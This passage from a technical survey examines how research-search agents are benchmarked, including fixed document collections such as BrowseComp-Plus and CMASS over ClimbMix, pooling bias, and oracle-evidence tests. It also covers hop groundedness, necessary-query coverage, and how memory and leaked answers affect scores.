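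Results for individual questions were much less stable than the averages. For the stronger systems, coverage of a question with commercial search was a moderate to good predictor of coverage with the fixed service. Scores for writing quality agreed less, and citation scores agreed least. Some of this variation would appear even if a system ran twice with the same search service, and the comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of changing services. The averages can support a ranking of systems, but a tester investigating why an agent failed on a particular question with the fixed service can't assume that it would also fail on the live web.

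Even with a fixed service, nobody knows which of the 87 million pages are relevant to a question, or whether those pages are enough to answer it, so measuring evidence recall requires a collection with labelled evidence.

### Building a collection around the questions

BrowseComp provides only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find the evidence for BrowseComp-Plus. They gave o3 each question with its answer and prompted it to search the web for support. o3 returned a table listing each clue, the URL of a supporting page and the relevant passage. They then used software to download the pages.

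Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the results. For each clue, they marked the supporting text, and they decided whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. When they checked samples of one another's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

| Stage | Questions left | Main reasons for losses |
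|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | – |
| o3 proposes evidence | 1,142 | o3 broke the required format or was not confident enough to answer |
| Software downloads the pages | 1,005 | At least one page did not exist or could not be downloaded |
| People verify the evidence | 830 | The evidence was incomplete and people could not complete it |

Chen and colleagues added distractors, documents on related subjects that don't answer the question, because a collection of supporting pages alone would be far too easy to search. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and Google returned up to 100 results for each query. After removing duplicates, they had 100,195 documents. On average, each question has 76 distractors, and 2.9 of its evidence documents contain the final answer.

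This process removed about a third of the questions, and the rest are not a random sample. Some of the removals are useful, since a question with a wrong reference answer is unlikely to have supporting evidence. But the process also removed questions whose evidence is so obscure that o3 could not find it even when given the answer, and questions that depend on sites that block automatic downloads.

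The filtering probably also favoured questions that need fewer pages of evidence. If each page has a 2% chance of failing to download, a question that needs three pages has a 94% chance of being kept, and one that needs 15 has a 74% chance. Running the same agent on the live web with both the 830 remaining questions and the 436 that Chen and colleagues dropped would show whether the filtering made the benchmark easier.

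The collection also makes evidence unusually easy to find. It contains a page for every clue, and most of the distractors were included because they resemble something in one of the questions. On the live web, the evidence may not exist, and an agent has to look for it among pages on every other subject.

### What a larger collection changes

Chen and colleagues tested whether 100,195 documents were enough by adding a sample of educational web pages, which brought the total to 9,771,311. By their counts, the expanded collection is about 98 times the size of the original, though they describe it as roughly ten times larger.

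The effect depended on the retriever. With BM25, the share of evidence documents in the top 100 results rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, but with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B it fell from 47.7% to 37.6%.

A dense retriever compares the query with each document separately, so new documents can push the old ones down the list but can't change their order. BM25 can reorder the old documents because it also weights each word by its rarity in the whole collection (IDF). The word "bridge" may be common in a small collection built around puzzles about places, and rarer among ten million general pages. Chen and colleagues think that better estimates of rarity explain BM25's improvement. Some of the dense retriever's measured losses may not be real, because nobody checked whether any of the added pages were also relevant.

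They then ran two models on both collections:

| Model and retriever | Accuracy, original collection | Accuracy, larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, dense | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Search-R1-32B, dense | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Search-R1-32B, BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the original collection is adequate because the larger one does not change the ranking of retrievers. The dense retriever stayed ahead, but for Qwen3-32B its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 on the larger collection. Testing on the original collection therefore seems to inflate the benefit of a better retriever. Both models also search fewer than twice per question on average, so the test is weak evidence about agents that search 20 times or more and can recover from poor results.

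### A collection assembled without the questions

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, started with an existing collection, ClimbMix, and asked which questions it could support. NVIDIA selected ClimbMix's 553 million documents for training language models rather than for a benchmark. The resulting question set, CMASS, first appeared in August 2026.

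For the first release, an AI agent split each of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions into hops and used BM25 to search ClimbMix for a document stating each hop. It judged 326 questions answerable, but only 65 had support for every hop, including hops that only confirmed an answer the other clues already settled. One question about a film was excluded because no document gave the birth date of the original book's author, even though the other clues were enough to identify the film. After a separate agent and the researchers checked the results, 57 questions remained.

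A revision in October 2026 expanded CMASS to 423 questions. It has 80 from BrowseComp-Plus, 71 from DeepSearchQA, 68 from Total Recall QA and 204 from HotpotQA. The researchers also audited the questions against the collection, which exposed several kinds of error:

- A HotpotQA question asked how often Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize. The stored answer was five, but ClimbMix recorded another shortlisting in 2019, so they dropped the question.
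- A question about US states had a stored answer of eight. One of the eight did not meet the conditions, so they changed the answer to seven.
- A question about petrol prices covered 2020 to 2023, but the table in the collection ended in April 2023. They shortened the period to the end of 2022.

Selecting questions in this way makes the collection more natural but the questions less typical. Only 57 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions remained. Questions whose clues all appear in ClimbMix probably concern better-known subjects, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 70.2% of the 57 from memory, compared with 46.1% of all 830. Using BM25 to find the evidence may also have favoured questions that share distinctive words with that evidence.

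In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses on collections of very different sizes, with 830 questions over 100,000 documents, 232 over six million Wikipedia articles and the 57 over ClimbMix. They note that closed collections don't capture how the web changes but allow controlled comparisons of models, retrievers and harnesses. However, each collection has its own questions, so a lower score on ClimbMix would not by itself show the effect of size.

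Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues changed only the collection, keeping the same 57 questions, retriever and harness. On ClimbMix, GPT-5.6 Sol made 63% more tool calls but answered three fewer questions correctly, and its evidence recall fell from 84.3% to 21.4%.

The fall in recall is less serious than it looks. A question in BrowseComp-Plus has about six evidence documents, but 43 of the 57 questions have between 50 and 300 in ClimbMix, because many pages state the same fact. If a question has 200 evidence documents, a recall of 21.4% means the agent found about 43, which could be far more than it needs. But those 43 could all support one hop and leave another unsupported, since about a quarter of the hops have more than 40 supporting documents and more than a tenth have only one or two. The extra tool calls are therefore stronger evidence than the fall in recall that ClimbMix is harder to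 search.

### Pooled judgments and the agents behind them

Judges can't read 553 million documents for each question, so researchers who build search collections usually use pooling. They run several systems, have judges assess only the documents those systems return, and treat all others as irrelevant.

Pooling favours the systems that contributed documents to the pool. Suppose a collection contains 100 relevant documents, 60 of which are in the pool, and two agents each find 30 of the 100, a true recall of 30%. Agent A contributed to the pool, so all 30 of its documents count and its measured recall is 30/60, or 50%. Agent B came later, and ten of its documents were not in the pool, so its measured recall is 20/60, or 33%.

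Most of the judgments in the October version of CMASS come from the searches that the researchers used to build it. Three agents then ran on the questions and returned 41,312 question–document pairs that nobody had judged. A rule for each hop picked out 4,403 of these for judging, and the rest count as irrelevant. Including duplicates of the documents that passed, this added 3,456 relevant documents to reach a total of 40,736:

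| Agents that found the document | Relevant documents added |
|---|---|
| Only GPT-6.1 Sol | 598 |
| Only Gemma 4 31B | 1,005 |
| Only Qwen 3.5 9B | 1,353 |
| Two of the three | 440 |
| All three | 60 |

About 86% of the additional documents were each found by only one of the three agents. A fourth agent would therefore probably find relevant documents that are not on the list, and it would get no credit for them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments favour the three agents.

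The agents' own contributions make up only 8.5% of the total, so the advantage should be small for an agent with high recall, but it could matter more for a weak one. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, the documents that only Qwen found make up 1.4% of the relevant ones. That share could matter because Qwen's recall was only 2.6% in the first release, before pooling. A tester could measure the advantage by removing the documents that only one agent contributed and recalculating that agent's recall.

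The searches used to build CMASS ran on the same BM25 index that all three agents used. A dense retriever might find relevant pages that use different words from the query, and each would count as a mistake. BrowseComp-Plus has a similar problem because its evidence documents come from o3's searches and the students' additions.

### Training on local search

The live web causes the same problem in training as in testing, on a larger scale. DR Tulu 2, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes local environments built to train a 4-billion-parameter model to do research on the general web, in finance and in science. An agent explored a set of documents and wrote questions, each with a way to check the answer. Software then predicted the queries a model in training might send, fetched matching pages from the web once, and stored them.

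Chen, Faria and colleagues trained one version of the model on live search and another on the stored pages, then tested both on the live web:

| Model | Accuracy on the live web | Search fees in training | Time spent waiting for searches, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.5% | – | – |
| Trained with live search | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Trained with local search | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

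The model trained locally did at least as well as the one trained on the live web, for about 1/260 of the search fees. Local search also let the researchers speed up training by adding processors, while limits on live queries capped the speed. Earlier studies found that local training gave worse results. The choice of documents may explain the difference, because with the same training questions, the model did better when trained on the expanded collection than on a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

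This is encouraging for fixed collections, but it is only indirect evidence about their use in testing. It shows that skills learned with local search carry over to the live web, but agents could still get different scores, or even rank in a different order, in the two settings.

The study also found that training with a weaker retriever made the model search more persistently, and that the model then did better on the live web than after training with a stronger one. An environment can therefore be useful for training because it is harder to search than the real web. In a test, that added difficulty would distort the scores and might hurt some agents more than others.

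## Telling failures of search from failures of reasoning

An agent that gets BYD's gross profit per vehicle wrong may never have found the annual report, or it may have found the report and multiplied the wrong figures. A better retriever could fix the first failure but not the second. Accuracy alone can't distinguish them, but with a fixed collection, testers can change one part of the system at a time. They rely on three comparisons:

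- Keep the model and change the retriever. The difference in accuracy is what the retriever is worth to that model in that harness.
- Keep the retriever and change the model. The difference combines everything the model contributes, including its queries, its decision to stop, its reading of the results and its memory.
- Hand over the evidence documents and remove search. Accuracy with this oracle evidence is the share of questions that the model can answer when it has nothing to find.

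### All three comparisons on BrowseComp-Plus

Chen and colleagues made all three comparisons in 2025, though they ran only two models with oracle evidence. The dense retriever is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | BM25 | Dense retrieval | Oracle evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | – |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | – |
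| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Every model did better with dense retrieval. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B each gained about 14 points, while GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 more than doubled their scores. Even with the same model, changing the retriever changes the queries, because the model reads each set of results before writing its next query. The gain therefore includes better queries as well as better rankings.

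Comparisons between models that use the same retriever are harder to interpret. With dense retrieval, GPT-5 scored 60 points higher than Qwen3-32B, but it also averaged 21.7 searches per question, compared with 0.9 for Qwen3-32B. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which model reasons better over documents. Changing a single model's reasoning effort has the same problem, since higher effort also makes it search more.

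With oracle evidence, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.4% to 83.3%. Fifty of its errors came from documents too long for its context window, and it answered 89% of the other questions correctly. It trailed GPT-4.1 by 25 points with dense retrieval but by only 10 with oracle evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that open models were nearly as good as commercial ones at answering from evidence, and that the open models' main weakness was combining reasoning with search. Annotators confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer the 54 questions GPT-4.1 missed with oracle evidence, so those misses were reasoning errors.

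The retriever is probably not responsible for all of the 58 points between GPT-4.1's scores with dense retrieval and with oracle evidence. In the search runs, the model saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the opening of any document that contained it. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, with slightly more searches, so perhaps 8 of the 58 points came from reading too little of each document. GPT-4.1 also chose to stop after an average of 8.7 searches.

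High scores with oracle evidence are also specific to this kind of question. On MoNaCo, where a question can need dozens of pages, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 reached only about 59% F1 when given all the evidence.

### Whether keyword search is the bottleneck

The gains from dense retrieval suggest that keyword search was limiting the agents. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, tested this by building a better harness around BM25. In Pi-Serini, each query retrieves up to 1,000 documents, but the model first sees extracts from only the top five. It can then page further down the saved list or read a document in parts. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1% accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus with this harness, and its searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents.

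Hsu and colleagues also ran GPT-5 and regraded its 2025 runs with their own judge, so the accuracy figures below are comparable. All three systems used BM25.

| | GPT-5, 2025 harness | GPT-5, Pi-Serini | GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.3% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| Evidence documents returned by search | 61.7% | 90.5% | 94.7% |
| Evidence documents shown to the model | 61.7% | 62.7% | 73.6% |
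| Evidence documents opened or cited | – | 45.7% | 58.9% |

GPT-5 with dense retrieval in the 2025 harness scored 73.0%, slightly below its score with BM25 in Pi-Serini under the same judge. BM25's poor scores in 2025 were therefore due in large part to how testers had set it up and what the agent could do with the search results.

One problem was the constants in the BM25 formula. The software's defaults, *k₁* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, suit short passages. Hsu and colleagues used *k₁* = 25 and *b* = 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one under the defaults and 7.4 times as much under the new setting. This helps with long web pages, where a single mention may be incidental but repeated mentions suggest that the page is about the subject. Setting *b* to 1 fully corrects for document length. On a sample of 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the new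 constants raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Hsu and colleagues chose them using questions from BrowseComp-Plus, so the gain could be smaller on another collection.

These results undermine the claim that keyword search sets a low ceiling on an agent's performance. They don't show that BM25 is as good as dense retrieval, because Hsu and colleagues did not run a dense retriever in Pi-Serini. GPT-5 might have scored well above 74.6% with one.

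GPT-5.5 had 94.7% recall but saw extracts from only 73.6% of the evidence documents, so its lower accuracy of 83.1% does not necessarily reflect poor reasoning. The recall figure counts all 1,000 results for each query, most of which the model never saw. GPT-5.5 searched 13.5 times per question on average, so up to 13,500 documents, or about 13% of the collection, could count as returned. In a test with GPT-5.4, increasing the results per query from 5 to 1,000 raised the share of evidence documents returned from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share shown to the model never exceeded 74.7%.

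The difference between recall and accuracy isn't a rate of reasoning errors, because recall is a share of documents and accuracy is a share of questions. An agent can answer a question correctly after seeing four of its six evidence documents, or fail after seeing five.

GPT-5's accuracy was 16 points higher in Pi-Serini than in the 2025 harness, probably more because it read more of each page than because it found more pages. It saw almost the same share of the evidence documents in both harnesses, and slightly more of the documents that contain the answer in Pi-Serini (70.0% against 66.5%). But in Pi-Serini it opened an average of 3.9 documents per question, whereas the 2025 harness gave it only extracts.

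### Evidence the agent found and did not use

Testers can also sort an agent's errors by checking its search logs. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same dense retriever and harness. They called a failure a retrieval gap if the agent had retrieved no document containing the answer, and a utilisation gap if it had retrieved at least one.

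Retrieval gaps accounted for 52% to 64% of the errors for five of the models and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. These shares can depend heavily on how one treats runs that end without an answer. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 69.2% and 68.6%, but 16.5% of Kimi's runs ended without an answer, compared with only 0.7% of DeepSeek's. Among runs that produced an answer, retrieval gaps made up 24% of Kimi's errors, while DeepSeek's share must have stayed at about half or more. A better retriever would therefore probably help DeepSeek more, even though the two models would rank about equally on a leaderboard.

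The method probably overstates how often agents fail to use good evidence. It counts a failure as a utilisation gap if the agent retrieved even one relevant document, including when the agent saw only an extract that didn't contain the answer. The agent may also have lacked other documents it needed to recognise the answer as correct.

Li and colleagues found a similar mixture when they compared a dense retriever with command-line tools for searching the raw files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly only with the command-line tools, and 76 only with the retriever. The retriever had returned every document containing the answer for 59 of the 176 questions, some of them for 83, and none for 34. This fits their explanation that the tools help mainly inside documents the agent has already found. The tools were much less effective in larger collections. On a sample of 100 questions,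 accuracy fell by 13.6 points when the collection doubled to 200,000 documents, and it was 37.5% at 400,000.

*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) describes agents that search, receive plausible extracts and answer without opening any passages. More reasoning effort doesn't reliably prevent this, but blocking the final answer until the agent has read something can correct some of the wrong answers. The LiveBrowseComp study also reports cases where agents retrieved evidence but did not use it.

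Many failures involve both search and reasoning, because an agent has to reason about what to look for. Hsu and colleagues give an invented example of an agent looking for a ramen shop near Tokyo station with a red lantern outside. The agent tries a well-known chain, Ichiran, but can't confirm that it matches. In their logs, GPT-5.5 tended to drop a candidate it couldn't confirm and return to the original clues, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for information about the candidate. Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% in Pi-Serini, 13 points lower than GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues' method would class many such failures as retrieval gaps, even though the retriever returned good results for a bad query.

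*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) found a related pattern in seven agents that shared a retrieval pipeline. After several rounds, they stopped finding new relevant documents and kept returning to ones they had already seen. The study suggests that the agents lost track of which of the question's conditions they had satisfied. If so, a better retriever would not necessarily help.

### Hop groundedness

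Evidence recall doesn't show how the documents an agent found are spread over a question's hops. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, address this with hop groundedness, the share of a question's hops that at least one retrieved document supports. If *H(q)* is the set of hops in question *q*, *D(h)* is the set of documents that support hop *h*, and *R(q)* is the set of documents the agent retrieved, then

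$$\text{hop groundedness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\frac{\left|\{h\in H(q): D(h)\cap R(q)\neq\varnothing\}\right|}{|H(q)|}$$

where *N* is the number of questions. Suppose a question has four hops, with 100, 40, 2 and 1 supporting documents and no overlap between them. An agent that finds 50 documents for the first hop and none for the rest has a recall of 35% and a hop groundedness of 25%. An agent that finds one document for each hop has a recall of only 3% and a hop groundedness of 100%, and it is in a much better position to answer.

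These are the October 2026 results for GPT-6.1 Sol, which searched ClimbMix with BM25:

| Source of the questions | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with search | Hop groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 52.5% | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.4% | 90.1% | 75.7% |
| Total Recall QA | 86.8% | 94.1% | 79.7% |
| HotpotQA | 89.7% | 94.6% | 90.2% |

On the DeepSearchQA questions, Sol answered 90.1% correctly, while its searches supported only 75.7% of the hops on average. Memory probably explains much of the difference, since Sol could answer 70.4% without searching. Some hops are also unnecessary to get the right answer. In the questions that ask for a set, about 35% of the hops rule out a candidate, such as a country that narrowly misses a threshold. An agent can leave that country off its list without finding a page that rules it out. Documents that nobody judged may also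 have supported some hops.

Hop groundedness can also be too generous. A document counts as soon as it appears in the search results, even if the agent saw only a preview of up to 500 characters and never opened it. The measure therefore shows that support was available, but not that the agent relied on it.

The difference between finding evidence and using it is clearer in the weaker models. On Total Recall QA, Qwen 3.5 9B grounded 85.8% of the hops, more than Sol's 79.7%, but answered only 57.4% of the questions correctly. Poor retrieval can't explain why it did so much worse than Sol. Sol's better memory may explain part of the gap, because Qwen's closed-book accuracy was 39.7%, less than half of Sol's.

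### Why oracle evidence does not identify the cause

Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions in CMASS when it had to search. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues removed its tools and supplied the evidence documents for those 34 questions, it answered 32 correctly. They caution that the test doesn't distinguish evidence that Sol never found from evidence that it found and misused, so search may not have caused all 32 failures.

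Supplying the evidence removes documents that could mislead the model. *DRNOISE (2026)* tested agents whose sources included a document with a false answer. The agent usually found some truthful evidence too, but it answered only 12 of 100 questions correctly, or 28 when instructed to verify what it retrieved. Oracle evidence would exclude the false document and probably prevent many of those errors, even though the agent had usually already found some truthful evidence. The agent also searched less deeply when the false document was present, so the errors had more than one likely cause.

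The oracle test also changes how the evidence reaches the model. In the search runs, Sol saw five short previews at a time and could read only the first 200 lines of any document it opened. In the oracle test, it received all the evidence together, working through the documents in batches before answering if they were too long for its context window. Easier access to the right text can help by itself. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that could filter pages by fields such as the title and open a single section instead of a whole page. With the same underlying text, the agent scored slightly higher than the best conventional version on three benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.1 points, and used 21% to 51% fewer tokens.

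The choice of documents in the oracle test is a clue to the answer. If four of the six pages given to a model mention the same botanist, the model can probably guess whom the question describes before checking any conditions. An agent that has to search must first think of that botanist among thousands of others, which takes reasoning that the oracle test does not measure.

Chance matters too, because the test gave Sol a second attempt only at the questions it had missed. If Sol had an even chance of answering each one correctly on an ordinary rerun, it would get about 17 right with no change to the search. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran each condition once, so the size of the chance effect is unknown. Chance is unlikely to account for all 32, but the supplied evidence may have made the difference for fewer questions than that.

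A tester could narrow down the cause of a failure by giving the model, in a fresh prompt, exactly the documents that the failed run retrieved. If the model answers correctly every time over several attempts, the original run had found enough evidence and mishandled it. If it fails with those documents but succeeds with oracle evidence, the retrieved documents probably lacked something it needed. The oracle evidence also leaves out the failed run's distractors, so the tester could add them back to see how much their removal had helped.

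### Queries the agent never sent

When evidence is missing from a log, the retriever may have ranked the right page too low, or the agent may never have searched for it. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced LiveDRBench, a benchmark that helps to tell these two failures apart. Its 100 tasks on the live web include finding a material with certain measured properties, a dataset with particular features, or a flight incident from its description.

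LiveDRBench grades a list of claims instead of a finished report, so writing quality doesn't affect the score. Each claim can have supporting claims, and a system gets no credit for a right answer if all of its supporting claims are wrong. For the materials tasks, a system has to name both the material and the paper that reports the measurements. OpenAI's deep research system had an F1 of 0.50 for materials and 0.74 for papers, but only 0.31 when both had to be right. Its average across all tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.33 for Perplexity's system and 0.24 for Google's.

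In a 2026 version of the work, Java and colleagues added a measure of the share of necessary queries an agent covers. Necessary queries are the smallest set of searches that would find and extract the information a task asks for. For the question about four car makers, the set might contain eight searches, one for each company's profit and one for its sales. An agent that never looks for the fourth company's sales covers seven of the eight, or 87.5%, and no retriever could make up for the missing search.

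| System | Necessary queries covered | Independent queries | Queries that depend on earlier results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 64 | 34 |
| DeepResearcher, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 25 | 15 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 24 | 39 |

The systems covered about half of the necessary queries. Java and colleagues conclude that search breadth is the bottleneck, but their figures only partly support this. OpenAI's system sent the most independent queries and had the highest coverage, but DeepResearcher covered more than Google's system with about a sixth as many queries. Choosing the right queries seems to matter at least as much as sending many.

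An agent may not need a separate query for every question, since it may be able to supply a fact without searching or find a page that answers several questions at once. Logs of commercial products may also be incomplete, because they show summaries of the products' reasoning. Low coverage is therefore better evidence of a planning failure when the final answer also lacks the facts that the missing queries would have found.

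## Answers from memory and answers leaked online

An agent can get a question right without making most of the searches that its writer had in mind. Take the invented question about a Nordic novel by a pharmacist, whose English translator once played chess for their country. An agent could avoid the intended search in three ways:

- The model knows the facts. Its training text covered the novel, the author and the translator, and it can put the pieces together.
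- The model trained on the test. Its training text included the question itself, along with the answer.
- The agent finds the test online. A search returns a page that reproduces the question and its answer. Researchers call this search-time contamination.

Knowing the facts is a real ability that would help with similar questions, although it is weak evidence of how well the agent searches. A memorised or copied answer key helps only on the test. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) call memorised test material internal leakage and test material found on the web external leakage. They accept agents using such pages in everyday work, but not in an evaluation.

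The usual control is closed-book accuracy, which can't separate knowledge from memorised questions because both raise the score. It also can't detect leaked answers that the agent finds while searching.

### How much models answer without searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) reports closed-book tests of six models on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of BrowseComp-ZH questions correctly. The average over all models and benchmarks was 38.9%.

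These figures are pass@4, so MiniMax M2.5's average accuracy on BrowseComp could be between 11% and 44.5%. The models were also instructed to make their best guess when uncertain, but few BrowseComp answers are easy to guess, so most of the right answers probably came from something the models had learned.

Closed-book scores vary greatly between models, so a tester can't reuse an old score for a new model. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini answered between 61% and 69% of HotpotQA questions without searching, depending on its reasoning effort, but only 2% of BrowseComp-Plus. The full GPT-5 answered 26.2% of BrowseComp-Plus, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 46.1%.

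A large part of a high score with search can come from memory. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro with search (73.0% pass@4 compared with 69.8%), but search added only 28.5 points to MiniMax's score, compared with 49.4 points to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek ran the closed-book test with its reasoning mode off, which may have lowered its score without search and made its gain look larger.

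With the newest models, the benefit of search can be hard to detect on some tasks. *MagTrace* (2026) compares closed-book answers, a single search and a full agent on a task about the magnetic order of materials. When the model was Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, the full agent clearly beat closed-book answers. The difference could have been due to chance for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, partly because these two could recall details of some materials that Sonnet 5 could not.

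### Working out what search added

CMASS, the set of 423 questions adapted to the fixed ClimbMix collection, has closed-book scores for every model tested. On its 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% from memory and 85.0% with search. If search never loses an answer that the model already knew, it solved 32.5 of the remaining 47.5 points, or about 68%. In general,

$$\text{share of the remainder solved}=\frac{a_{\text{search}}-a_{\text{closed}}}{100-a_{\text{closed}}}$$

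where the two values of *a* are accuracy in percent. The table applies this formula to the scores that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues published in October 2026. Each cell gives closed-book accuracy, accuracy with search and, in brackets, the share of the remainder solved.

| Source of the questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 52.5 → 85.0 (68%) | 16.3 → 27.5 (13%) | 5.0 → 16.3 (12%) |
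| DeepSearchQA | 70.4 → 90.1 (67%) | 23.9 → 38.0 (19%) | 12.7 → 39.4 (31%) |
| Total Recall QA | 86.8 → 94.1 (55%) | 50.0 → 66.2 (32%) | 39.7 → 57.4 (29%) |
| HotpotQA | 89.7 → 94.6 (48%) | 36.8 → 65.7 (46%) | 27.5 → 70.1 (59%) |

The formula gives a minimum because misleading documents can make a model miss questions it answered correctly from memory. Sol answered 42 of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory and 68 with search. If it missed five of the 42 when it searched, it must have solved 31 of the other 38, or 82%. Results for each question would show how many it missed, although with one run per condition, some differences between the two runs would be due to chance.

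The formula is also a poor way to compare models. On HotpotQA, Qwen solved a larger share of its remainder than Sol did, but that does not mean it searches better. Sol has a very good memory, and its remainder was only the 21 questions it could not answer that way, while Qwen's was 148 questions, many of them presumably much easier.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues caution that the closed-book scores don't separate memorised questions from knowledge and inference, but their revisions to the questions provide some evidence that Sol used knowledge or inference for some answers. Sol answered 59 of the 68 Total Recall QA questions correctly from memory. The researchers had changed the answers to 16 of the 68 while adapting them, so even if Sol got the other 52 right, it must have given the new answer to at least seven of the 16. It could not have memorised those answers from the original benchmark,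 so it must have known or worked out the facts.

### Searching with the evidence removed

*LiveBrowseComp* includes a second test, in which agents can search as usual but can't find support for the right answer. The researchers took the BrowseComp-Plus collection and removed every document that supported an answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones.

| pass@4 | No tools | Search, evidence removed |
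|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with search than without it. The paper interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and calls this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. On this view, a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches turn up nothing useful.

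But an agent may be right to withhold a guess it finds no support for, since failing to find support in a large collection is a good reason to become less confident. The models also had different instructions, to commit to their best answer under the closed-book prompt and to avoid unsupported speculation under the default search prompt. Some of the 20-point fall may therefore come from agents following their instructions.

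To find out how much, a tester could use the same prompt in both conditions and ask for a best guess at the end of every run. The tester could also count how many lost answers became refusals and how many became wrong names. A refusal would be reasonable, but a wrong name would mean the misleading documents had fooled the agent.

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time, with rates ranging from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

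Both findings are consistent with agents relying on guesses, but each has another explanation. A good searcher also forms hypotheses. For example, an agent might read the clue about the chess-playing translator and decide to look up old Olympiad teams, generating the query itself without knowing the answer. An agent may also ignore evidence because it supports a clue the agent has already checked. The low rate of evidence use is more worrying when the agent then answers incorrectly, so separate rates for right and wrong answers would be useful.

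### Questions about recent, obscure facts

The benchmark LiveBrowseComp is an attempt to rule out memory as an explanation for correct answers. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the researchers built it. The answer to one question is the title of a short art film about diaspora, and a clue about a budgeting method from the 1970s identifies one of the film's two production companies.

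The construction process had several stages:

1. Software collected recent records from six sources that cover news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.
2. Filters removed well-known events and facts that might soon change. For news, this cut 459,000 articles to about 1,000. For films, the filter favoured those with few votes and no box-office revenue.
3. Trained writers turned the remaining records into questions that required several steps. The answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.
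4. Four language models attempted each question eight times with search tools, and people checked whether any of their alternative answers also fitted.
5. Three other people tried each question. If any of them solved it within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped it.
6. Reviewers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they found replacements for all of them, the question went too.

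All the models scored below 2% without tools and between 28.0% and 43.2% with search. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
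| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
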